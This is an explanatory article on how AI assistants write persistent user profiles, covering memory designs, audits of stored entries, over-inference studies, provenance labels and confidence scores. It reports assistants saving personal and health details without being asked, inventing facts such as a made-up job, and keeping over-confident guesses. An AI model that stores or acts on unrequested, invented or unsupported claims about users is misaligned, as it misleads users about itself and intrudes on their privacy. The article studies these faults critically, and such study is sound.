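# What an AI assistant should store in its profile of a user

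## What a persistent profile is and how an assistant writes one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own, such a model retains nothing about a user between conversations, so the companies behind the assistants have added memory software. This software collects statements about the user from past conversations and condenses them into a persistent profile, a text or set of notes that it keeps and gives to the model in later conversations, before the model answers. Each statement in a profile, such as "is vegetarian", is called an entry.

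A profile may cover a user's job and diet, but also an illness, a political opinion or a bad month. Software writes most of it, usually while the user is doing something else. The companies that make assistants decide which remarks to record and what evidence an entry needs, and they have changed those decisions several times since 2024.

### How a profile differs from other kinds of memory

The context window is the amount of text that a model can process at one time, measured in tokens (units somewhat shorter than a word). Both the current conversation and the profile have to fit into it. In *Mem0*, a paper on the memory system that their company sells, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue that pasting every old conversation into a larger window would not replace a profile. The windows they list run from 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 to at least 10 million for Gemini, but months of use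 eventually outgrow any of them. Models also make poorer use of distant text. If a user mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming and then asks about dinner, the one useful remark is thousands of tokens back, before all the code. In the paper's tests, the memory system used over 90% fewer tokens than feeding in the whole history and cut the slowest response times by 91%.

Search over old chats fetches passages when a question calls for them, without condensing the conversations in advance. Gemini gained this feature in February 2025, as Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. Claude still offers it alongside its profile. Users on paid plans can ask what an earlier chat covered, and the search appears as a visible step with links to the chats it found. *O-Mem*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference,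 argues that such search falls short because it looks for passages similar in meaning to the question. A request for weekend plans brings up earlier talk of weekend activities but misses the user's health condition, which ought to shape the plan. *O-Mem* builds a profile so that the memory can answer "What kind of person is this user?"

Users write custom instructions to tell the assistant what it should know and how it should respond, whereas software writes most of a profile. The distinction is less clear when a user tells the assistant to remember something and the software saves it as a profile entry.

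Training changes the numerical parameters of the model that everyone uses, while a profile changes only the text the model receives. However, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left a separate setting on.

### Why anyone wants one

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced ChatGPT's current memory system in June 2026, gives the example of a user who asks what to buy to use TTL with "my underwater photography setup". TTL lets the camera set the flash strength automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT lists flash types, triggers, cables and housing parts. It adds that the camera, housing and flash system must all match, but leaves the user to work out which ones do.

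With a memory, the assistant bases its answer on the user's Sony A1 II in a Nauticam housing and two named models of underwater flash. It recommends a specific trigger by part number and warns that probably no single trigger will give TTL on both flashes.

OpenAI picked this example to advertise a product, and it is an easy case because the stored facts are dull, directly relevant to the question, and tedious to retype. But it clearly shows the benefit, since a user who doesn't know that the housing matters would not have thought to mention it.

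### From a remark to an entry

Mem0 is a good example of the process because its makers published the steps. The first is extraction, in which a model picks statements about the user out of a conversation. In the 2025 version, extraction starts whenever a new pair of messages arrives, typically one from the user and the assistant's reply. The software combines this pair with a running summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages to form a prompt. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the experiments, then extracts candidate facts from the new pair only, using the summary and older messages as context.

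The next step is merging. For each candidate, the software finds the ten stored entries closest in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near one another. The model receives the candidate and these ten entries and selects one of four operations. The examples below assume that the profile already contains "is vegetarian".

| Operation | When the model selects it | Effect on the profile | Example of a candidate |
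|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | No stored entry has the same meaning | The software creates a new entry | "plays the cello" |
| UPDATE | The candidate adds detail to a stored entry | The fuller version replaces the old one | "is vegetarian and avoids dairy" |
| DELETE | The candidate contradicts a stored entry | The software removes the stored entry | "has gone back to eating meat" |
| NOOP (no change) | The candidate brings nothing new | None | "does not eat meat" |

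The language model judges what counts as a contradiction or as added detail in each case, with no fixed rule. In the pseudocode at the end of the paper, the DELETE branch removes the contradicted entry without adding a new one. If a user went back to eating meat, the profile would lose "is vegetarian" and gain no entry about the change.

Mem0 has since abandoned half of this scheme. In *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (April 2026), the company reports that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. For example, if a user moved from New York to San Francisco, the old system would keep only the new city, and a later mention of "your old neighborhood" would refer to nothing on file. The new version only adds entries, so both cities stay on file, and the software ranks the current one higher when it looks entries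 up. On LoCoMo, a test that asks questions about long conversations between two people, the score rose from 71.4 to 92.5.

That gain can't be attributed to keeping old entries alone, because in the same release Mem0 also changed its search method and began storing the assistant's statements. LoCoMo also measures whether a system can retrieve a fact, not whether the fact was worth storing. The store now grows without limit, and Mem0 suggests in its documentation that developers who need to keep it small use expiry dates or a periodic clean-up. An assistant with a short profile still has to replace and discard text, so the four operations of 2025 still describe its choices fairly well.

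*O-Mem* handles merging differently. Its software separates attributes of the user from events in the user's life, and a model decides whether to add each new item, ignore it or use it to update an existing one. People mention the same hobbies repeatedly, so similar attributes accumulate. The software links each attribute to the one closest in meaning, and the model condenses each linked group. A dozen remarks about trail shoes, sore knees and a half-marathon might become "is a committed runner", which the user may never have said.

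Mem0 stores its entries in a database along with their embeddings. A variant of Mem0 stores a graph instead, with people and places as points and relations such as "lives in" as labelled links between them. When a relation goes out of date, the software marks it invalid but leaves it in the graph. Microsoft stores Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox.

In the last step, the software inserts the profile into the next prompt. It can select the entries that seem relevant to the question, as Mem0 does, or supply the whole profile every time. ChatGPT was supplying the whole profile in spring 2025, according to *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who drew on an investigation by Johann Rehberger. It added a detailed summary to the context at the start of every new chat, whatever the subject, instead of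 searching old chats as Willison had expected. When he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. He also had to rerun an experiment on whether a model could guess the location of a photograph, because the model already had his location from earlier chats.

### The designs now in use

ChatGPT has had three memory designs. The first, saved memories, arrived in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI now compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

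In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that synthesises a profile from many past conversations without the user asking for it. The profile Willison extracted from his own account a month later had four headings: preferences about responses, highlights of past topics, "Helpful User Insights" and metadata. One entry described him as an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans. The metadata included his average message length and the share of his recent messages that counted as "good interaction quality" (25%).

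The third design, from June 2026, uses a more capable version of dreaming and no longer needs the notepad, though users can switch back to it where that option is available. In OpenAI's own tests, each design recalled facts about users more reliably than the one before. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile users see as coherent prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. This profile is a summary, and OpenAI notes that it may omit details ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT looks for relevant context in the user's history only when that is likely to improve the response.

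Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from prose to separate notes. Claude's older memory, which a small number of organisations still have, summarised a user's chats into a single synthesis every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* introduced the replacement, in which Claude adds to a list of short files, one per topic, during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude already has the new date in the next chat. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the files typically contain the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and their preferences about communication and code. Each project, a workspace for related chats, has its own memory, which Claude uses alongside the general one. Claude leaves sensitive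 topics such as health and religion out of memory unless the user opts in.

Google distinguishes between instructions and insights. Users can write instructions for Gemini, which stay until they delete them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that the Memory feature refers to a user's saved chats and generates "personalised insights" from them, and that it may use sensitive information in them. Google added a page summarising all this only in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the page is officially available to adults in the United States with a paid plan, although it also worked on a free account outside the country.

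Microsoft documents three stores for the workplace version of Copilot: custom instructions, saved memories and details that Copilot infers from chat history. Saved memories remain until the user deletes them. Inferred details change over time, and Copilot may drop older ones. Of the four companies, Microsoft distinguishes most explicitly between saved and inferred information, but even Copilot saves some memories without being asked.

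### Maya's seven remarks

Maya is an invented user who talks to this kind of assistant about whatever comes up. Over a few weeks she makes seven remarks.

1. She wants a dinosaur book for a six-year-old.
2. While drafting work emails, she asks for short answers without bullet points.
3. She says that creatine, a supplement popular with people who lift weights, damages the kidneys. The assistant disagrees.
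4. She has cried most evenings since a separation.
5. Her brother has a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder.
6. She is a nurse on night shifts.
7. She flies to Lisbon in July.

Maya never asks the assistant to remember anything. ChatGPT's 2024 design relied on strong cues, so it probably would not have saved most of her seven remarks. A background process that reviews whole conversations can draw on all seven, including those she made in passing. A system like Mem0's would give the extraction model her remark about creatine together with the assistant's objection, and since April 2026 the objection could become an entry too.

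## What the user said, what follows from it, and what is guessed

When Maya asks for a dinosaur book for a six-year-old, the extraction step could produce "asked for a dinosaur book for a six-year-old", "buys presents for a young child" or "has a six-year-old". The first is what Maya said, the second is likely, and the third may be wrong. In a profile all three would look equally factual, and a model that reads them months later cannot check them unless the software has kept her original message.

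### Four grades of entry

Entries fall into four grades, according to how far they go beyond the user's words.

| Grade | How the entry relates to the user's words | Example of a remark | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | The user said it, in nearly the same words | "I'm vegetarian" | "is vegetarian" |
| Paraphrased | The entry rewords or condenses what the user said and adds nothing | "I need questions to ask at the end of my job interview" | "is preparing for a job interview" |
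| Inferred | The user did not say it, but it follows by one ordinary step | "My daughter starts school on Monday" | "is a parent" |
| Guessed | The remark is compatible with the entry but does not establish it | "I need a dinosaur book for a six-year-old" | "is a parent" |

"Is a parent" appears twice because the grade depends on the evidence as well as the entry. Inferred and guessed entries are both inferences, since the user stated neither. A guessed entry goes beyond what the evidence supports, which also makes it an over-inference, even if it happens to be true.

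The last two grades are the hardest to tell apart. One test is to imagine the user denying the inference. "My daughter starts school on Monday, but I'm not a parent" makes no sense without a long explanation. "I need a dinosaur book for a six-year-old, but I don't have children" is an ordinary thing for an aunt or a teacher to say.

Real entries are often harder to grade than these. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audits the entries that ChatGPT saved about actual users. One person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the request could have been for a friend's party, so the entry fails the denial test and counts as a guess. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, also rated it only weakly supported. Another person asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and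 ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. He could hardly deny that, so it is a fair inference, and the judge rated it as one.

In a third case, a user asked what Schopenhauer meant by a sentence about the knowing subject, and ChatGPT noted that the user was "exploring" the philosopher's concept and its implications for knowledge. GPT-4o, the judge, rated this a logical inference, which seems generous. A student with an essay due, or someone who saw the quotation on a poster, could ask the same question, and "exploring" implies a continuing interest.

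A fourth user asked ChatGPT to give a named person, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation. The resulting entry described this person as a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message had not mentioned fashion, so ChatGPT seems to have invented the job and then saved it.

### What ChatGPT stored

Dash and colleagues obtained their data through European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users requested their files and donated them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 of the 80 were men. The files log every call to ChatGPT's memory tool, so the researchers could match each entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries about 65 of the participants, an average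 of roughly 32 each.

ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without being asked. The researchers searched the triggering messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found only 84 requests. Their search would miss requests worded differently, but Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined a larger set of 12,112 entries from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6% of them.

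Of the 2,050 entries, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. Among these, 41% included a name and 40% an attribute of the person's economic, social or cultural identity. Special-category data, which the law protects most strictly, appeared in 7% of all entries, and health accounted for 61% of those cases. Among participants, 91% had at least one entry with personal data, 54% had one with special-category data, and 35% had one about health. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels, and on a sample of 100 entries it agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

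The audit also found psychological content in 52% of entries. The researchers used seven categories from theory of mind, the branch of psychology that studies how people work out what others think and feel. An entry could belong to several. Among the psychological entries, the shares were:

- desires, 73%
- intentions, 16%
- emotions, 14%
- beliefs, 11%
- knowledge, 7%
- perceptions, 7%
- understanding of non-literal communication, such as tone, 2%

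The 52% is less intrusive than it sounds, because "desires" covers preferences and goals as well as deeper wishes. Under that definition, "prefers short answers" would probably count as psychological. Emotions appear in about 7% of all entries, but one of those entries recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another noted a fear of failure in career decisions.

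Garimella found less cause for concern overall in the larger sample. About 65% of its entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Names appeared in 14.6% of entries, close to the roughly 11% implied by Dash and colleagues' figures. Locations appeared in 4.2%, economic details such as occupations and employers in 5.8%, and family details in 3.7%. Another 5.8% identified someone other than the user, and more than a quarter of users had at least one such entry. Only 84 entries, from 46 users, were classed as "highly sensitive", but one of these entries contained a complete database username and password from a student's homework.

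Garimella calls the analysis a first pass. GPT-5 did the labelling for under $10, and the post reports no check against human labels. Garimella also had GPT-5 label each entry as stated or inferred but does not give the result, so the smaller audit is the better source for the grades. Both analyses cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. The prose profile that has replaced it, which The Decoder described, condenses many conversations at once and may well contain a larger share of inferences.

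### What the 84% measures

Dash and colleagues calculated what fraction of each entry's words appeared anywhere in the user's history, and the average was 84%. In their abstract, they report this word overlap as 84% of entries being "directly grounded in user context", and take it as a sign that the entries represent the conversations faithfully.

An entry can share most of its words with the user's message and still get the meaning wrong. Suppose a user writes "My sister is afraid of flying" and the software stores "User is afraid of flying". The entry is about the wrong person, yet four of its five words appear in the message, an overlap of 80%. A long history also raises the overlap because it contains most common words somewhere. The average overlap was 84% with the full history as the source, 63% with the whole conversation, and 47% with only the triggering message. The full history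 also includes earlier entries, which ChatGPT wrote.

The same paper includes a more useful measure, GPT-4o's rating of how well the user's history supported each entry. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups, about 9% of entries or roughly three per participant, were guesses. Two researchers rated 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

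The 9% could be too high because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. It rated one entry giving a user's name as unsupported, although the name may well have come from a file attached to the request for a cover letter. The 9% could also be too low because the history GPT-4o read included earlier entries, so it could have counted an old guess as support for a new one.

### What models make up when a task invites it

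A second study, *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), found a much higher figure. It tested 12 models on 150 invented people, or personas. Each persona has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model receives only three facts. One persona, for example, works as a software engineer at a Seattle start-up, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over the coffee. From these facts, the model has to complete six tasks, such as writing a letter of recommendation or describing the user's home.

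Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then split each response into separate claims about the user and sorted them into four classes. Grounded claims restate one of the three facts, and reasonable claims go one common-sense step further. Stereotype claims rest on an assumption about a group, such as software engineers, and fabricated claims rest on nothing. The measure of over-inference is:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims

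Across 143,616 claims, the over-inference rate averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Fabrication (31.1% on average) was about three times as common as stereotyping (10.5%). A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

The rate depended heavily on the task.

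| Task | Grounded claims | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 26.0% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 27.0% |

A gift can follow from a stated hobby, such as a chalk bag for the climber. A convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements, and the three facts include none, so the models invented leadership and mentoring. The scoring counts a claim as unsupported even when the request practically requires it. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rates for such tasks an upper bound.

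The personas also fell into three groups of 50. The rate was 44.8% for personas who fit common expectations of their occupation and 37.0% for those who defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds. All 12 models showed this gap. The rate for neutral personas was 43.9%, close to that for the stereotypical ones. Surprising facts therefore seem to discourage assumptions more than ordinary facts do.

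Having each model check its own claims may not be a reliable safeguard against over-inference. After every task, the models classified their own claims. Qwen3-8B marked only 13.0% of its claims as over-inferences, the lowest share of any model, but the judge found that it had the highest rate. Kimi K2.5 marked 58.2%, while the judge found 43.1%. Across the 12 models, lower self-reported rates tended to go with higher judged rates (a rank correlation of −0.60), though with so few models the uncertainty range just includes zero. The most likely explanation is that some models label more strictly than others.

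Self-checking worked better within a single model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, each model's self-reported rate scored between 0.58 and 0.83 at picking out its worse responses, and nine of the 12 models reached at least 0.74. A developer could use self-checks to find one model's doubtful claims, but not to decide which model to trust.

The models did far better when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer from the three facts. The judge marked 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. This test may be more lenient than the over-inference rate, since an unsupported claim can still be correct, but the difference is large enough to suggest a rule for extraction. The software should ask the model separately what follows from the user's words, and should not collect facts from answers the model wrote for another purpose.

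The study ended with a small pilot on memory, in which each model kept a list of what it had inferred over eight rounds of conversation with two personas. GPT-5.5's list grew from an average of 18.5 attributes to 125, while that of GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, stayed at about 15. Growth was to be expected, because the prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. It is more worrying that the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for one persona even after that persona described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". *HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory systems, likewise found that errors build up during extraction and updating and then carry over into answers.

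### Why the two studies differ

The two sets of results fit into the same grades.

| Grade | ChatGPT's stored entries, Dash and colleagues | Claims made in six tasks, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | 25.9% |
| Inferred | 14% | 32.5% |
| Guessed | 9% | 41.6% |

The first column covers notes that ChatGPT chose to save, judged against months of a real person's messages. These notes usually start from something the user said. The second column covers what models wrote when given three facts and a request that called for many more. The judges and their instructions also differed, so the gap between 9% and 41.6% does not show that one set of models was more careful than the other.

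The 9% figure is more relevant to what a profile contains. The higher figure matters if the assistant's own answers can become entries. An invented line in a dating profile does little harm if the user deletes it. But if the system also stores the assistant's statements, as Mem0's now does, that line could later be used as a fact about the user.

Users may see no use in an assistant knowing something about them, even when it has guessed correctly. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) generated inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and had these users rate 215 of the inferences. The users considered 166 (77.2%) accurate, but saw no use in the assistant knowing 23 of those. One participant accepted an inference about how she plans things but could not see how it would be useful to the system.

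### The dinosaur book as a sum

The probability that Maya has a child depends on how many users are parents and on how much more often parents ask for a young child's book than other users do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of an assistant's users are parents and that 15% of parents ask for such a book in a given year, three times the 5% rate among everyone else.

Out of 1,000 users, 400 are parents, and 60 of them ask. Of the 600 who are not parents, 30 ask. That makes 90 requests, 30 of them from people without children. If the software stores "has a child" every time, it is wrong in 30 cases out of 90, or one in three. The general formula, Bayes' rule, gives the same result:

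P(parent | asks) = (0.40 × 3) ÷ (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1) = 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 2/3

The request raises the probability that the user is a parent from 40% to 67%, which is weak support for a sentence that the assistant will treat as true from then on. The result depends on numbers that the extraction model doesn't have. If only 20% of users were parents, the entry would be wrong more than half the time. If 40% were parents but they made the request ten times as often as non-parents, it would be wrong about 13% of the time.

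### Recording where an entry came from

One remedy is to record the source of every entry. Sun and colleagues recommend marking stored information as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence, and treating inferences without a link as hypotheses. The software has to mark each entry when it writes it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, points out that anyone checking an entry without source information can examine only its wording.

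Current memory systems differ in whether they keep the source of an entry. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Mem0 loses the record of where an entry came from when it updates the entry, but this describes an overwriting design that Mem0 has since dropped. Memobase deletes its sources, while Supermemory keeps the passage that an entry came from. ChatGPT's inferred profile of 2025 included some evidence in its text. Willison found that the entry placing him in Half Moon Bay included the words "Explicitly referenced multiple times", along with the topics and months.

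The label on each detail has to distinguish what users say about themselves from material they supply for a task, and both from what the assistant wrote. Recording only "from a user's message" would not be enough, because people type and paste many things that do not describe them. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, one participant had pasted in a job description, and the system took a detail of the job to be a fact about the applicant. Another had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the system recorded an interest in acting. Others found traces of someone else who used the same account. All this text came from the user's side of the conversation, so the simpler label would have marked it as stated.

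Labels also have to survive when the software shortens the profile. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 invented claims in two ways. One version gave the source and certainty in labelled fields, and the other put the same information in brackets after the claim. Two Claude models then compressed the notes to an extremely tight word limit. Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, while Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. Even with labelled fields, Haiku lost the uncertainty, or the whole claim, in most cases at this limit. It would be safer for the software to store the label in a separate database field that the model doesn't rewrite.

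### Confidence scores

Provenance shows where an entry came from, while a confidence score estimates how likely it is to be true. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed example, a general user model. The software observes what a person does on a computer, through screenshots or emails, and uses a language model to write statements about them. Each statement comes with a confidence from 1 to 10, a score for how fast it will go out of date, links to the supporting observations and a written explanation. If someone opens a wedding invitation, the statement that they are invited to a wedding gets full confidence, while "needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

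When a new statement resembles an old one, the software retrieves both and the model revises them. In an example from the paper, the model had recorded with confidence 6 that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing". Then the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model revised the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and raised the confidence to 10. That is a large increase for one more observation, and the statement now claims a habit of distraction when the earlier one described only viewing recipes.

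In the main test, 18 people each supplied 200 emails and judged a sample of the results. They rated 76% of the statements accurate, including every statement with the highest confidence. The system had a Brier score of 0.17, where lower is better. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0.

That result is not very impressive, because giving every statement the same 76% confidence would have scored about 0.18. In a later trial, five people ran the software on their own computers for five days, and the score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that comes from rating everything 50%. In both tests, most of the error came from true statements given low confidence. For a profile, this is the better kind of mistake, since a cautious threshold would leave out some true entries but admit few false ones.

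By contrast, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, also found overconfidence on a task closer to profiling. Six models had to match three answers to an exam question about happiness with the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. Three of the models did no better than guessing, yet gave an average confidence of 73% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 assigned the 17-year-old's formal answer to an adult in 90% of trials. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers, and for some it went with fewer. Lee used only three texts, all deliberately atypical for their writers' ages, so the study shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

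Part of the problem may be that models rate their own work. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. A memory system could similarly request an entry's confidence score in a separate prompt that presents the entry as someone else's.

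Even then, a confidence score cannot correct a mistake about where a statement came from. One participant in the email study received a statement about their interests that came from a phishing message, and said it had a "decently high confidence rating". ChatGPT's 2025 profile rated confidence in words instead of numbers. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), the investigation by Johann Rehberger that Willison drew on, quotes one entry that gives Rehberger's first name and another about why he was testing ChatGPT's memory. Both have the label "Confidence=high", although the first is a plain fact and the second interprets his motives.

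Confidence scores are useful for deciding which inferences to check first. Before using them to decide what to store, a company would have to compare each model's scores with users' corrections.

### Waiting for more evidence, or asking

Requiring repeated evidence would prevent many of the errors that users complain about. A participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues objected that if she mentioned something once, the system held it as "a large core memory". A clear statement such as "I'm vegetarian" doesn't need repeating, but the rule makes sense for habits and interests that the software infers from requests. A single request for bands like Nirvana could be for anyone, but five requests over several months, for different bands of the same kind, would make an interest in that music a fair inference.

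The repeated evidence has to be independent. Suppose Maya mentions something unrelated to the book that parents mention three times as often as other people. The odds that she is a parent rise from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, and "has a child" would then be wrong one time in seven. But if she asks for a second dinosaur book for the same six-year-old, the odds hardly change, since a fond aunt would do that too. Counting mentions can easily mislead. In Willison's profile, the evidence for "avid birdwatcher" included pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios. An entry can also prompt replies that seem to confirm it. If the profile contains "has a child", the assistant may suggest activities for families, and Maya's polite reply could look like new evidence.

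Asking the user is more direct. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing each new inference together with the messages behind it, so that the user can accept or reject it before the assistant relies on it. One participant in the trial by Shaikh and colleagues also wanted the software to check its low-confidence statements with them first. Answering these questions takes time and patience. The older ChatGPT list would have required only a modest number of them. About 23% of the entries in the audit were inferred or guessed, or about seven per participant over at least three months. A system that infers 15 new attributes in every conversation, as GPT-5.5 did in the memory pilot, could not ask about all of them.

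Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users what a message could reveal and suggests another wording before the message reaches the assistant. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In their tests, over 94% of the reworded messages no longer attributed the sensitive information to the user. The rewording removes the user's statement, but a system that turns "bands like Nirvana" into "likes Nirvana" might still guess that the user smokes cannabis. The tool also leaves users to protect themselves from a profile they did not ask for.

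A guess is worth storing only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. If p is the probability that an entry is true, b the benefit if it is true and c the harm if it is false, then p × b must be greater than (1 − p) × c. For example, if "has a child" has a two-thirds chance of being true, it is worth storing only if the harm of a false entry is less than twice the benefit of a true one. Shaikh and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide when their assistant should interrupt someone with a suggestion.

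Storing "has a child" in Maya's profile would have a small benefit, perhaps a few suggestions that suit a family. It could also do considerable harm, because she has mentioned a separation and the assistant might ask how her child is coping. The assistant should leave that entry out and store "asked for a dinosaur book for a six-year-old", with the date and a link to the message, which is enough if she returns for another book. If a later answer depends on whether the child is hers, the assistant can ask her.

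## Preferences, and what recommender systems show is worth recording

Maya's second remark, made while drafting work emails, is a request for short answers without bullet points. This looks simpler than the dinosaur book because she is stating her own wishes, but the software still has to decide how broadly to apply them. "Prefers short answers" would affect everything she asks from then on, including questions about travel or health, whereas "wants short answers when drafting work emails" would affect only her work emails.

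Recommender systems, which choose films, songs and products for people, have faced similar problems for much longer than AI assistants. Their designers disagree about whether to rely on what people say they like or on what people click. Some researchers now want these systems to keep written profiles, much like an assistant's, instead of numerical records.

### Kinds of preference

The word "preference" covers several kinds of entry, which need different evidence and do different amounts of harm when an assistant ignores them.

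| Kind | Example | Evidence needed | If the assistant ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "no bullet points" | One clear request | The user has to ask again |
| Constraint | "is vegetarian" | One clear statement | The answer is useless, or harmful if the constraint is medical |
| Taste | "likes Nirvana" | A statement, or repeated requests | The suggestion is less appealing |
| Goal | "wants to eat less meat" | A statement | The advice may work against the user's plans |
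| Preference read from behaviour | "usually picks the cheapest option" | Many consistent choices | Usually little |

The wording of an entry also determines what it rules out. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish four types of preference in *Towards Natural Personalization*. "Likes jazz" allows any other music, while "dislikes jazz" excludes only jazz. "Listens only to jazz" excludes all other music, and "prefers jazz to rock" ranks one above the other. Software that shortens "listens only to jazz" to "likes jazz" loses the restriction that should have limited its suggestions.

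### Whether behaviour shows what people want

Suppose someone says they want to eat less meat but keeps asking for steak recipes. Developers of recommender systems have mostly sided with behaviour in such conflicts, a habit that Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) criticise in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. A recommender should give people what they want.
2. People's choices show what they want.
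3. Choices are easier to collect than opinions, and they predict later choices better.
4. Therefore, when a person's words and choices conflict, the system should follow the choices.

Experience supports the claim about prediction. Ekstrand and Willemsen quote Amatriain's observation, based on work at Netflix and elsewhere, that behavioural signals are "almost always" better. Clicks and purchases also accumulate without effort from the user, while ratings and surveys take time.

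They mainly object to the claim that choices show what people want. A person may choose something because nothing better is available. Netflix judged its recommender largely by whether people watched films, and its executive Neil Hunt pointed out in a 2014 talk that this measure cannot distinguish someone who enjoys the service from someone addicted to it.

The person who asks for steak recipes may not really care about eating less meat, in which case more steak recipes are a good recommendation. Or they may care and be failing, in which case each new recipe reinforces a habit they want to break. The record of requests is the same in both cases, and a system that correctly predicts the next steak recipe scores well in both, so its accuracy doesn't show which one is true.

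Defenders of behavioural data can point out that people also misreport their tastes, but this does not make choices a reliable record of what someone wants. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that some users do not understand their own desires. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) warn that what people say they prefer may not match what they select. They add that many people lack the vocabulary to describe their taste beyond something like "I like sci-fi".

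Radlinski and colleagues suggest a profile that separates preferences the user has expressed or confirmed from those the system has inferred. An assistant could store both "wants to eat less meat" and "often asks for steak recipes", along with the source of each. When the two conflict, it should generally follow the stated goal, because the user chose to say it and can easily withdraw it. If the user asks for a steak recipe, the assistant should still provide one, but if they ask what to have for dinner, it can suggest something else.

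Inferring a preference from behaviour takes a lot of evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of personalised assistants, started from more than a million anonymised social-media events supplied by Meta. Only about 5% were explicit signals such as likes and comments. Nearly 64% were skipped posts, and a skip can mean dislike, distraction or fast scrolling. *PersonaMem-v3* therefore gave each explicit event that supported a preference one point and each implicit event half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit (20 likes, for example) and 50 if it was implicit (100 lingering views). A short-term interest needed only three points.

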